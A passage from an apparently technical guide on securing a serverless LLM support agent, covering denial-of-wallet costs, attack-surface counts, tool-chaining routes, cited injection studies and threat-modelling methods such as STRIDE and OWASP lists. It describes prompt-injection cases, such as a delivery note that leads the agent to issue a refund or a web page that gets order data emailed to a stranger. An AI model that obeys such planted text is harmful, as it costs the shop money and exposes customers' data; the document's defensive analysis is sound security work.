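An attack can raise costs even when the customer gets a correct answer. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious MCP server that led agents through long chains of tool calls before giving them the right result, which raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The tool may not have to return anything false. In *OverServe* (2026), agents with access to an accurate status tool kept checking on a task whose pace did not depend on the checks. In two runs, 38 of the 42 calls were status checks, and the total was 8.4 times the normal number. Coding agents already have more expensive sessions. *SkillBloat*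 (2026) used poisoned skills, which are files of instructions for an agent, to raise the cost of one very simple task from $0.21 to $5.41.

### What 10,000 emails could cost the shop

Suppose the orchestrator and the tools each have half a gigabyte of memory, and every tool call takes one second. An ordinary message keeps the orchestrator running for 20 seconds and uses three tools. An attacker's message makes the agent fetch 40 pages and keeps the orchestrator running until Lambda's 15-minute limit. The model charges below are averages that Zhang and colleagues measured, and the function charges use 2026 prices without the free allowance.

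| | Ordinary message | Attacker's message |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's running time | 20 s | 900 s |
| Tool calls | 3 | 40 |
| Function charges | $0.0002 | $0.008 |
| Model charges | $0.014 | $0.82 |
| Total for 10,000 messages | about $142 | about $8,280 |

The model accounts for about 99% of the cost in both columns, so an owner who watches only the Lambda bill would miss nearly all of the attack's cost.

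If the attacker spreads the 10,000 emails over a month, the shop receives about 330 extra messages a day on top of its usual 5,000. Its monthly bill rises from about $2,130 to $10,400, so 7% more mail makes the agent almost five times as expensive to run. The real figure could differ a good deal, because the average for normal sessions comes from only nine sessions, and their task was different from the one in the attacks. A shop that uses a cheaper model would lose less.

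The figures in the table also hold only if the shop pays for each email once. When an orchestrator reaches the 15-minute limit, the run fails and Lambda retries it automatically, and each retry can incur another set of model charges.

### Limits on copies, loops and spending

The simplest response is a concurrency limit, which caps the number of copies of a function that can run at once. Setting it to zero stops the function completely, and AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* recommends this for a function caught in a loop. However, Kelly and colleagues point out that such limits can turn denial of wallet into denial of service.

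Suppose the shop lets up to ten copies of the orchestrator run at once. Its 5,000 daily messages keep just over one copy busy on average, but ten of the attacker's emails can occupy all ten for 15 minutes while other customers wait. The attacker can also keep all ten busy around the clock, which would cost the shop about $33 an hour, or nearly $800 a day, because the limit doesn't control the cost of each copy's model calls.

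Lambda also checks for loops, in which a function's output triggers the same function again. It attaches a counter to each event and blocks the next run after a function has run about 16 times in one chain. AWS (2026) extended this protection to all its commercial regions in August and turns it on by default. The email alerting the owner can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, but a metric in AWS's monitoring service changes as soon as Lambda stops a call.

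This check would miss the support agent's most likely loop. If the agent emails a customer whose mailbox replies automatically, the reply goes into the storage bucket and starts the agent again, and the agent answers it. AWS can follow a chain through its storage buckets, message queues, notifications and event buses, but not through email or other services such as its DynamoDB database, so each automatic reply would look like a new event. The agent that fetches 40 pages wouldn't trigger the check either, because the web-page function never starts the orchestrator.

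To catch loops that Lambda can't detect, AWS recommends alarms for unusual activity and for spending above a chosen amount. A billing alarm goes off only after the shop has spent the money, and an alarm on the AWS account may not cover a model from another company.

A spending limit inside the orchestrator is better suited to this attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a set of checks that run before each model call and limit the size of the prompt, how fast it grows, the number of tool calls and the total cost. In replays, the checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks. With a limit of $0.10 per conversation, the attacker's 10,000 emails would cost the shop little more than $1,000. Some overspending is possible because the checks can stop the next call but can't undo the one that crossed the limit.

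Such limits can also interrupt legitimate work. One fixed limit on tool calls stopped all 60 of the longer test tasks, which needed 8 to 12 steps. In another test, an agent with a fixed budget of $0.10 finished 13 of 24 tasks. It finished 22 when it could spend up to $0.16 after making verified progress, though the larger budget may explain much of the difference. The shop is less likely to have this problem, because an ordinary conversation about a broken mug needs only four model calls and should cost a cent or two.

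The orchestrator can also save money by shortening old tool results before resending them. Deleting them is cheap but breaks tasks that depend on them. In tests with two providers, agents completed only 2 of 12 such tasks after deletion, compared with 10 and 11 when the program replaced the old results with short summaries of the facts.

The shop will probably have to build these limits itself. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public MCP projects and found such safeguards in only 17, just one of which limited cost. They reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, who closed the report and replied that the application running the agent is responsible for deciding how tool results return to the model.

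## How does the attack surface grow as functions are added?

The support agent has five tools. If the shop also wants it to change delivery dates, check stock and reply to reviews, the developers will write a function for each job and add it to the model's list. The danger of a new function depends partly on what the other functions can do, so the exposure can grow faster than the number of functions.

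### A measure of attack surface

*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) divides an attack surface into methods, channels and data items. Methods are code that takes in data from outside or sends it out. Channels are the connections outsiders use to reach that code, such as network sockets. Data items are stored objects, such as files, that both the system and an outsider can use. An attacker who can't send data to a program directly may still be able to write it to a file that the program reads later.

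Each resource counts according to its damage potential *d* divided by the effort *e* an attacker needs to use it. The measure consists of three separate sums, over the methods *m*, the channels *c* and the data items *i*:

(Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i))

| Term | Ordinary software | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | code that receives or sends data | the orchestrator and the five tool functions |
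| Channels | sockets, named pipes | the chat endpoint, the mail trigger, the interface for invoking functions |
| Data items | files, cookies, database records | delivery notes, stored emails, help documents, conversation memory |
| Damage potential | the method's privileges, the channel's protocol, the item's type | for a function, mainly what its execution role permits |
| Effort | the access rights an attacker must acquire | none for an email, an account for the chat, a staff login for the help documents |

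The refund function belongs in the first row even though it never reads outside data directly. Manadhata and Wing also count indirect entry points, which receive outside data through other code. A delivery note can influence the refund function through the order function and the model.

The effort term changes most in an agent. In an ordinary system, a stranger has no right to call the refund function, so the effort would be high. In the support agent, the stranger only has to get a sentence to the model, for example by email. If the refund function has a damage potential of 8 and the effort falls from 4 to 1, its ratio of damage to effort rises from 2 to 8. These numbers are illustrative, and Manadhata and Wing acknowledge that choosing the values is subjective. Their damage estimates cover technical harm but not lost money, which the shop would have to add.

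Adding resources to an otherwise unchanged system provably increases the set of possible attacks. However, the attack surface measure scores each resource separately and adds up the scores, so a tool that reads web pages contributes the same amount whether or not the agent can also send email, although the combination is much more dangerous than either tool alone.

### Counting calls and routes

The number of places where text can enter the model grows in proportion to the number of tool functions, because each tool adds two: its description and its results. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested the same hostile text in both places and found that prompt-based defences protected them unequally.

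The number of possible calls between functions can grow much faster than the number of functions. If every function has a wildcard permission to invoke the others, each can call *n* − 1 functions, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) possible calls. If each function may call only *c* named functions, the total is *nc*. An attacker who takes over a function or steals its credentials can make any of the calls that function is allowed to make.

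An attacker who has hijacked only the model needs a route from untrusted text to a harmful action. If *u* tools return text an outsider can influence and *w* tools can change or send something, there are *u* × *w* such routes. The table assumes that *c* is 2 and that *u* and *w* are each 40% of *n*.

| Tools | Possible calls with wildcards | Possible calls with two named functions each | Routes from untrusted text to action |
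|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 380 | 40 | 64 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 100 | 400 |

Going from 5 tools to 50 multiplies the calls under narrow permissions by 10 and the routes by 100.

The support agent has the four routes in the first row:

| Route | What an attacker could try |
|---|---|
| Look up order → Issue refund | claim in a delivery note that the shop has approved a refund |
| Look up order → Send email | use a delivery note to have order details sent to another address |
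| Fetch web page → Issue refund | put a false refund policy on a page that supposedly shows the damage |
| Fetch web page → Send email | have the page ask for a copy of the conversation |

Narrowing the permissions between functions doesn't close these routes. The shop's tool functions don't need to be able to call each other, so *c* can be zero, but the routes still pass through the orchestrator, which has to be able to call all five tools.

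The number of routes also depends on how the developers classify the tools. The document search returns untrusted text if a dishonest employee can edit the help pages, and the web-page tool can send data out in the URL it requests. Counting those abilities gives three tools that return untrusted text and three that can send data out. That makes nine routes, including one that uses the web-page tool both to read the hostile text and to send the data. Hostile text can also arrive by chat or email without a tool fetching it.

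A new tool's effect therefore depends on what it does. In the 20-tool agent, which has eight tools of each kind, a tool that reads customer reviews adds eight routes. If the developers then add a tool that posts replies, that adds nine more. A tool that only calculates sales tax adds none.

If the mix of tools stays the same, going from 20 tools to 21 adds about 10% more two-tool attack routes, and the percentage shrinks with each further tool. Exponential growth would add the same percentage every time, so *Trivial Trojans* (2025) overstates the growth in these routes when it claims that each new MCP server "exponentially expands the attack surface". Counting chains of any length would give much larger totals, but long chains are harder to carry out.

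### Why the model can use a route that nobody built

In an ordinary program, an order record reaches the email code only if a programmer has written code to pass it on, and a reviewer can look for that code. In an agent, the model receives every tool's result along with the whole tool list, and it can copy anything from one tool's result into the next tool's arguments. For example, it can put a customer's address into the body of an email without any new code.

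*Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) describes an agent's tools as a pool from which the model chooses what to run and in what order. The paper notes that developers' documentation recommends importing a whole toolkit, so that the agent can pick the most suitable tool and doesn't fail because one is missing. As a result, a developer who only wants the agent to read mail may also give it the ability to send mail.

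Checking each call separately can miss an attack that combines several calls. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes an attack in which a database tool retrieves confidential records and an email tool sends them to the wrong person. Both tools may comply with the company's security policy. In the shop, looking up an order and emailing a customer are both routine, so to catch the attack a reviewer would have to notice that the recipient isn't the person who placed the order.

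Some pairs of tools fit together better than others. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, draw a graph that links two tools if the first returns a type of value that the second requires. They also add a link if a value from one tool's output often reappears in another's input during test runs. From this graph they calculate a blast radius for each starting tool:

blast radius = high-risk tools reachable from the starting tool / all high-risk tools

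If the shop classifies the refund and email tools as high-risk, an attacker who starts from the order tool can reach both, so the blast radius is 100%. Withholding the refund tool during a conversation about delivery dates would reduce the blast radius to 50%.

Luo and colleagues point out that two permission sets of the same size can differ greatly in security, because an attacker will choose the best starting point. One agent in their tests had 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk. Across three benchmarks, their method gave each role 78.3% fewer tools and cut the blast radius from 100% to 15.9%, while the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks.

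### Does a longer tool list make attacks more successful?

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) connected agents to between one and five MCP servers, one of which the attacker controlled. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models.

| | One server | Two servers | Three servers | Five servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
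| Attacks that spread to another server | not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

The increase is clear, but the number of servers may not be the only cause. The servers handled files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, so adding one also gave the agent new abilities. The figure for one server also equals the paper's overall result for a single type of injection, so the columns may not all use the same mix of attacks.

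A separate comparison is better evidence that the connections matter. When data could flow freely between servers, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time. Asking the user to approve each flow reduced that to 31.7%, and blocking the flows reduced it to 8.7%. But blocking also cut the share of tasks agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%, because many useful tasks need the same connections as the attacks.

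A longer list of tools can also make a particular attack less reliable. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised text that led an agent to choose a malicious tool. They tuned the attack on an agent with three tools, then tried it on agents with more. They also tested a version tuned on longer lists.

| Tools | Success of the attack tuned on three tools | Success of the attack tuned on longer lists |
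|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.67% | 100% |
| 5 | 66.67% | 83.33% |
| 8 | 33.33% | 66.67% |
| 20 | 0% | 66.67% |

The attacker does worse when the list differs greatly from the one used for tuning, but can recover much of the loss by preparing for a longer list. This experiment used one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and one scenario. Every result is a multiple of one sixth, so each probably comes from only a few trials.

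The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because extra tools can create more routes while making each one less reliable. In the worked example, going from 5 tools to 20 multiplies the routes by 16. Over the same range, the success rate of the better-prepared attack in Zhou and colleagues' test fell by only a fifth. If other routes behaved similarly, an attacker would still gain from the extra tools, though nobody has tested this directly.

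Shortening an agent's tool list helps only if it removes the tool that the attacker wants. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested this with about 100 simulated tools. Their agent was a simple program that followed every planted instruction if the tool it needed was visible. The table gives the average number of visible tools that could change or send something.

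| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Tools whose required information was available | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tool needed for the task | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next tool needed, with risky tools hidden until authorised | 0.18 | 0% |

Hiding about 90% of the risky tools made no difference, because the keyword search still showed the tool that the attack needed. A tiny reduction at the bottom of the table stopped the remaining attacks. Weighting the tools by severity didn't solve the problem either, since the keyword search lowered the weighted total from 95 to 7.77 and every injection still succeeded.

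Iyer and Babu repeated the last two tests with seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier. All seven had the same attack rates as the simple program, 25% and 0%. The 0% result is expected, since a model can't call a tool that the system withholds. The identical 25% results are weaker evidence of how easily the models were fooled, because the test forced them to choose a tool where the interface allowed it.

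*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found a similar effect in a small pilot with a Qwen model. Attacks succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs with ordinary tool calling and in none when the agent was shown about 2.4 tools at a time. The paper attributes the zero mainly to the tools the attacker needed being absent. But an attacker can also target the program that selects the tools. When a language model made the selection, it included a poisoned tool in all 39 tasks if the tool's description contained an instruction to always include it.

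None of these experiments separates the effect of the number of tools from the effect of what those tools can do. Zhou and colleagues come closest, but they measured whether the agent chose one malicious tool, not how many harmful combinations the other tools made possible. *INFUSE* (2026) analysed 26,220 attack runs on 19 models, but cautions that its comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of a broader attack surface, because the tasks also differed in difficulty and in which attacks they allowed.

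### How often tool combinations work

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers. After testing, they confirmed that 487 tools could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data over a network. Only two servers offered all three abilities, but an agent can combine tools from different servers.

The researchers built ten chains, each with one tool for every step. They paired tools at random across servers for nine chains and took all the tools for the tenth from one Microsoft 365 server. They then planted instructions in a web page or email and asked the agent to read it. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The agent ran its tools without asking a person for approval, which made the attacks easier.

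The only chain that never worked combined a web crawler, a work-planning tool and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks work better when the tools have related purposes. This is a concern for the support agent, because customers' orders, refunds and emails are closely related.

The model made a large difference too. The researchers tested seven models in several agent programs, using a chain that fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while attacks on DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually succeeded. The number of routes therefore shows what a hijacked model could do, but not how likely an attacker is to hijack it.

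An attacker can also insert a malicious tool between two legitimate ones. Li and colleagues tested an attack on an agent whose video-search tool required input in an unusual format. The malicious tool was presented as a way to prepare that input, so the agent called it before every search. In the shop, an attacker could describe a malicious address checker as required before sending any email, then use it to collect each customer's details.

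Li and colleagues tested 66 real tools from the LangChain and Llama-Index collections and found that an attacker could place a malicious tool before or after at least 75% of them. Of those vulnerable tools, the attacker could collect data from 72% and tamper with information from 68%.

*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes an attack that makes small changes to several of an agent's skill files. Each change looks harmless by itself, but together they cause damage when the agent uses the files in combination. Reviewing each file separately would miss the attack, and the number of pairs to review grows with the square of the number of files.

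Longer attack chains are usually less reliable. In *SynChain* (2026), agents passed an attack from one task to the next through material they had produced themselves. The average success rate fell from 72.59% for the shorter chains tested to 26.57% for chains one step longer. Giving every possible long chain the same weight as a two-tool route would therefore exaggerate the danger.

The position of the hostile text also matters. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) planted instructions in the result of a chosen tool call, with 20 trials for each position. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 60% of trials when the instructions were in the first result, 20% when they were in the second and 10% when they were in the third. If the same pattern holds for the support agent, the delivery note is an especially good place for an attack, because the agent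 often looks up the order first.

### Can splitting a function reduce the risk?

Counting functions can make a safer design look worse. Suppose the shop had started with a single function that could run any query on the orders database, issue refunds and send email. Under wildcard permissions, replacing it with ten narrow functions would raise the number of possible calls between functions from 0 to 90. But taking over one narrow function might give an attacker access to only the help documents.

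One tool in Zhao and colleagues' survey could run any command on the user's computer. It could fetch an attacker's text, read private files and send them out, so this one tool was enough for the whole attack.

Manadhata and Wing recognised this difficulty in their own measure. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores higher than a system with one entry point whose ratio is 999, although the first seems more secure. They therefore compare only similar systems, in which such extreme differences shouldn't arise. Their proof about adding resources doesn't cover splitting a function, which removes the original as well as adding new ones.

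Splitting the broad function can still lower the weighted sum if the permissions become narrower. Suppose the broad function has a damage potential of 100, and every function takes an effort of 1 to attack. If nine of the new functions have a damage potential of 2 and the tenth has 20, the total falls from 100 to 38. But if the developers give all ten the original function's role, each has a damage potential of 100 and the total rises to 1,000.

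Splitting does less to stop a hijacked model. If the orchestrator always offers all ten functions, the model can still do everything it could before, though it may need more calls. Splitting helps more if the orchestrator offers only the functions needed for the current task, or if the new functions accept fewer arguments.

For example, the shop could replace its email tool with three functions, one to confirm a refund, one to send a return label and one to ask for a photograph. Each would send a fixed message to the address on the customer's account. The agent would have seven tools instead of five, and the number of routes would double from four to eight. But a hostile web page could no longer make the email tools send an order record to a stranger, because the model would not choose the recipient or the text. The two refund routes would be as dangerous as before.

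The developers would also have to remove the old email tool from the list. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), agents used a more powerful tool than they needed in 40% of runs of one test. A stricter list of permitted tools stopped this but lowered task success by 10%. Similarly, the shop's agent couldn't complete its task when a customer needed an email that none of the three fixed messages covered.

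## How is a threat model for such a system made, and how well does it work?

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how they could do it and what the owner will do about it. Teams usually write one while designing a system, when changes are still easy to make. The support agent's threat model has to cover attacks that arrive as ordinary text as well as attacks on cloud permissions. The standard methods are older than LLM agents, and they work much better for attacks on permissions than for attacks through text.

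### The usual procedure

The team begins by identifying what it wants to protect and from whom. The shop's assets are its money, the payment key, its customers' details, its reputation as a sender of email and its computing budget. Attackers differ mainly in what they can do before the attack starts. A stranger can only send an email, while a customer can also use the chat and write delivery notes. A website owner controls a page that the agent may fetch. Some staff can edit the help documents or the prompt.

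Next, the team draws a data-flow diagram showing the outside parties, the processes, the data stores and the data flows between them. It then marks the trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts that the team trusts differently. Most threats appear at these boundaries, because the receiving part has to check how far its input can be trusted.

In most cloud systems, the main boundary runs around the cloud account, which is misleading for an agent. The arrow from the order function to the orchestrator is inside the shop's account, yet it carries a delivery note that a customer wrote. A team that looks for threats only where outside traffic enters would miss the teapot refund. It would do better to label each arrow with everyone who could have written its data. Nearly every arrow that feeds the model then crosses a boundary, including those from the help documents and the conversation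 memory.

The team then lists the threats to each part, ranks them by likelihood and harm, and decides for each one whether to add a control, remove the feature or accept the risk. For example, the shop might accept that its agent will occasionally refund 10 euros to a dishonest customer, but not that the agent can email order details to any address the model picks.

### STRIDE and its 42 entries

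The best-known aid for listing threats is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | someone pretends to be another person or program | a stranger forges a customer's address on an email |
| Tampering | someone changes data or code without permission | an employee rewrites the refund tool's description |
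| Repudiation | someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | a customer denies having asked for a refund |
| Information disclosure | data reaches someone who shouldn't have it | the agent emails one customer's order to another |
| Denial of service | legitimate users can't use the system | slow emails occupy every copy of the orchestrator |
| Elevation of privilege | someone gains powers that the owner never granted | a sentence in a delivery note triggers a refund |

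In the element-by-element version, a reviewer considers the relevant categories for each part of the diagram. All six apply to a process. The support agent has seven processes (the orchestrator, the five tool functions and the model), so they produce 7 × 6 = 42 entries. There are more of the other parts, but fewer categories apply to each. The count below leaves out the logs.

| Kind of part | In the support agent | Categories that usually apply | Entries |
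|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | 7 | all six | 42 |
| Stores | 6: prompts and tool definitions, secrets, conversation memory, orders, help documents, incoming mail | tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 18 |
| Connections | 17 | tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 51 |
| Outside parties | 5: customer, email sender, website, payment service, mail service | spoofing, repudiation | 10 |

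That makes 121 entries for an agent with five tools. At ten minutes each, they would take about 20 hours, so most teams will skip the entries that look unimportant.

The result also depends on how the team draws the language model in its diagram. The shop's model runs on another company's computers, so a reviewer could reasonably treat it as an outside party. Only spoofing and repudiation would then apply to it, and the table would lose its most important entry, elevation of privilege.

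### Three entries worked in full

**The refund function and repudiation.** The teapot customer typed only a question about a delivery date. If the shop later accuses them of fraud, they can truthfully reply that they never asked for a refund in the chat. The function's log records a call from the orchestrator with an order number and an amount, while the chat log contains only the innocent question. The model's input at that moment, which contained the delivery note, connects the two. If the shop doesn't keep that input and the customer can edit the note afterwards, the evidence is gone. The harm from a single refund is small, but it grows if the trick spreads. Saving the full input with every refund is a suitable control, but it creates another copy of customers' personal details, which needs its own entry under information disclosure.

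**The conversation memory and information disclosure.** In the chat, the orchestrator can use the login to find the customer's history. For an email, the obvious choice is the sender's address, which an attacker can forge. If a stranger wrote under a customer's address, the orchestrator would load that customer's history into the model's input. The agent's reply goes to the real customer, but the model also chooses the recipient when it calls the email tool, so the stranger can ask for a summary at "my new address". This threat deserves a high rank because the attacker needs only the victim's email address, and the history may contain a home address and months of complaints. The shop could prevent it by loading no history until it has verified the sender.

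The model is open to elevation of privilege because anyone whose text reaches it may influence which tools it calls, including every attacker on the shop's list. The damage extends to whatever the five tools allow. The model's training provides some protection, but the shop can't reduce its failure rate because the provider runs the model. The controls for this threat therefore belong elsewhere in the system, such as a limit in the refund function or a fixed recipient in the email function. A reviewer who insists on a control within the model will probably add a sentence to the prompt telling it to ignore instructions in customers' data. That might lower the failure rate, but it doesn't limit the damage when the model fails.

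### What the newer lists add

STRIDE sorts threats by their effect. It does little to help a reviewer imagine how an attack on an agent would happen, so practitioners supplement it with lists of known risks.

The wiki of OWASP's serverless project shows no published release of a risk list dedicated to cloud functions, though OWASP would be the obvious source for one. The project's provisional report reinterprets OWASP's 2017 list of web application risks for serverless systems. A speaker at Conf42 (2022), an online conference on cloud software, explained that the project had been asking for data for a few years and had received little.

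The Cloud Security Alliance's *The 12 Most Critical Risks for Serverless Applications* is a more specific list. It ranks injection through event data first, and also includes excessive permissions, badly stored secrets and financial exhaustion. Its most useful addition to STRIDE may be the entry for obsolete functions, cloud resources and event triggers. If a developer forgets the test address of the email function, it won't be on the diagram, and an element-by-element review will miss any threats to it.

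The current list for language models is the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) ranked using thousands of real incidents as well as experts' judgement. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the risks in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for searching), and improper output handling.

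Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists its main causes as too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. This risk doesn't fit naturally into STRIDE, because the problem exists before anybody attacks. For example, an email tool that accepts any recipient is excessive even if every customer is honest.

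A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers programs that act over many steps. OWASP (2025) released it in December after more than a year of work, with contributions from over 100 people. Its entries include agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and human-agent trust exploitation, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, also mentions cascading failures and rogue agents.

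The entry on human trust covers a weakness that a STRIDE reviewer would probably overlook. For example, Reco's sales assistant gave a considerate excuse for looking up another company's deals, and the weakness was in how a person read that excuse, not in the software. The agentic list also introduces "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. Least privilege would let the support agent have a refund tool if refunds are part of its job, but applying least agency also means deciding whether it should issue them without asking anyone.

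MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems. It is the counterpart to ATT&CK, which the nonprofit research organisation MITRE maintains for ordinary computer systems. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access, staying in the system or getting data out. One of these techniques is sending data out through an agent's own tools. A reviewer can use the stages to write out an attack as a sequence, which STRIDE doesn't encourage. The catalogue is weaker on faults in the shop's own rules, and the developers wouldn't learn from it that a refund should require a recorded return.

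The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO framework, which Ken Huang introduced in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers. A team using it looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross from one layer to another.

| MAESTRO layer | In the support agent | A threat to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | the hosted model | it follows a planted instruction |
| Data operations | conversation memory, help documents, orders | someone plants a false policy |
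| Agent frameworks | the orchestrator and its tool definitions | someone alters a tool's description |
| Deployment and infrastructure | functions, roles and stores | an attacker steals a role's credentials |
| Evaluation and observability | logs and traces | staff without database access read customers' details there |
| Security and compliance | approval rules and access policies | a rule exists only in the prompt |
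| Agent ecosystem | customers, outside tool servers, other agents | an outside server supplies a malicious tool |

MAESTRO's seven layers help a team remember to examine parts that are often left off the diagram, especially the logs and outside agents. They also suit a company where different people manage the model, the data and the cloud account. But MAESTRO gives no procedure for finding every attack that crosses layers, and seven layers form 21 pairs, before counting combinations of three or more.

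A comparison of six threats to the shop shows that the lists overlap heavily. The matches are approximate, and a dash means no entry fits well.

| Threat | STRIDE | Serverless list | LLM list | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery note triggers a refund | elevation of privilege | event-data injection | prompt injection | goal hijack |
| One broad role serves all functions | elevation of privilege | over-privileged roles | excessive agency | identity and privilege abuse |
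| Emails run up the model bill | denial of service | financial exhaustion | unbounded consumption | – |
| A false memory affects later chats | tampering | – | data and model poisoning | memory and context poisoning |
| A test function keeps a public address | spoofing, if the reviewer knows of it | obsolete functions | – | – |
| A friendly explanation wins approval | – | – | misinformation | human-agent trust exploitation |

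A team that worked through every list separately would record the delivery-note attack four times. OWASP removes some of this work by linking its LLM list to the agentic list, ATLAS and other catalogues. For the shop, it would be more efficient to keep one table of threats and check it against the lists at the end for gaps. The serverless and agentic lists would be the most useful for this because they overlap least.

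### Putting a number on each threat

Ranking threats requires a measure of their severity. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) combines STRIDE with two established scoring methods. It compiles 52 threats and 47 countermeasures from 198 papers on attacks and defences, then applies STRIDE to four examples: developing a model for a chatbot, running a chatbot on a user's device, using a model in a cloud application, and running an agent that assists a user.

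The researchers reworded the STRIDE categories for language models. For example, tampering covers training data, the documents a model retrieves, its inputs and outputs, and its configuration files. Their definition of information disclosure focuses on what the model memorised or retrieved. This is too narrow for the support agent, whose most sensitive data comes through tools.

One scoring method was version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight ratings, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how badly the attack affects confidentiality, into a score from 0 to 10. The other was OWASP's Risk Rating, which uses eight factors for likelihood and four for technical impact, each rated from 0 to 9. Its factors include the attacker's skill and motive, which CVSS does not rate.

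The two methods often disagreed. The OWASP method rated six of the 52 threats as critical, while CVSS rated none as critical. Theft of a user's chat history got a low score of 3.1 on CVSS, but the OWASP method rated it high. Moia and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect their own interpretation and should serve as references rather than exact measurements. They also left out the effect on a company's business, which is the main reason for a shop to care about refunds.

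For the four examples they used only CVSS and adjusted the scores to each setting. Impersonating a user scored 6.4 for the cloud application but 5.0 on a personal device, where the attacker would need physical access. This adjustment is an advantage over a general list because the score changes with the design. In the agent example, the closest match to the teapot refund is a malicious email whose hidden instruction the agent carries out. It scored 7.1 and was listed under remote code execution. The table has no separate entry for an agent that misuses a permitted tool without running code.

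The CVSS score for the teapot refund depends heavily on judgement. The attacker works over a network, needs an ordinary customer account and requires no action from anyone else. If the attack affects only the integrity (accuracy) of the shop's data, and not its confidentiality or availability, two ratings are still open to argument. The attack might count as complex, because the model usually refuses, or as simple, because anyone can write a delivery note. A wrong refund might be a low or a high loss of integrity. The combinations of these ratings give four different scores.

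| | Low loss of integrity | High loss of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Complex attack | 3.1 (low) | 5.3 (medium) |
| Simple attack | 4.3 (medium) | 6.5 (medium) |

Two careful reviewers could therefore rank the same attack very differently, one near the bottom of the list and the other much higher. CVSS 3.1 also has only two levels of attack complexity, so a reviewer who considered the attack complex for both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would give them the same score, although Sol is much easier to hijack.

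Past incident counts don't settle how likely an attack is either. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection would have missed OWASP's 2026 top ten if incident counts had determined the ranking, but practitioners put it first. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the top ranking then rests mainly on expert opinion, and experts could be overestimating a danger they hear about every day.

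A team can avoid part of the problem by ranking this kind of threat by harm alone, which doesn't require a probability that nobody knows. OWASP similarly recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will eventually follow an attacker's instructions. The shop would then treat hijacking as certain and estimate only what the refund and email functions would let the model do. This cautious approach could lead the shop to spend money defending a route that no attacker ever uses.

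### Attacks made of valid steps

A table with one row per part can miss attacks that combine several steps, and better scores can't fix this. Looking up an order and sending an email can each pass review, even though together they can send the order to a stranger. In AgentCorruption, the permission to list log groups would have looked harmless in its own row.

Reviewers can look for attack chains by starting from the harm and working backwards. For an unauthorised refund, they would ask what can call the refund function, then what can influence the caller, and continue until they reach something an outsider controls. In the teapot case, they would trace five steps, from the refund function through the orchestrator, the model and the order function to the delivery note, and each step is normal behaviour.

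A computer can do the same search for cloud permissions. *CloudLens* (2024) describes permissions in PDDL, a language for planning problems. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards, and a planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the attacker's starting position to a goal. The researchers tested it on 31 attack scenarios that the security company Bishop Fox had built to show how an attacker can use some AWS permissions to gain greater ones. It found all 19 scenarios that its PDDL model could express, which was 61% of the benchmark.

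The method suits attacks such as the PassRole chain, in which every step follows from a written policy. The shop could extend it to the agent by adding a rule that anyone who can write text the model reads can make the model call any of its tools. A planner would then find the teapot refund. It would also report every other route from untrusted text to a tool, whether or not the attack would work in practice, because it cannot represent a model that refuses most of the time.

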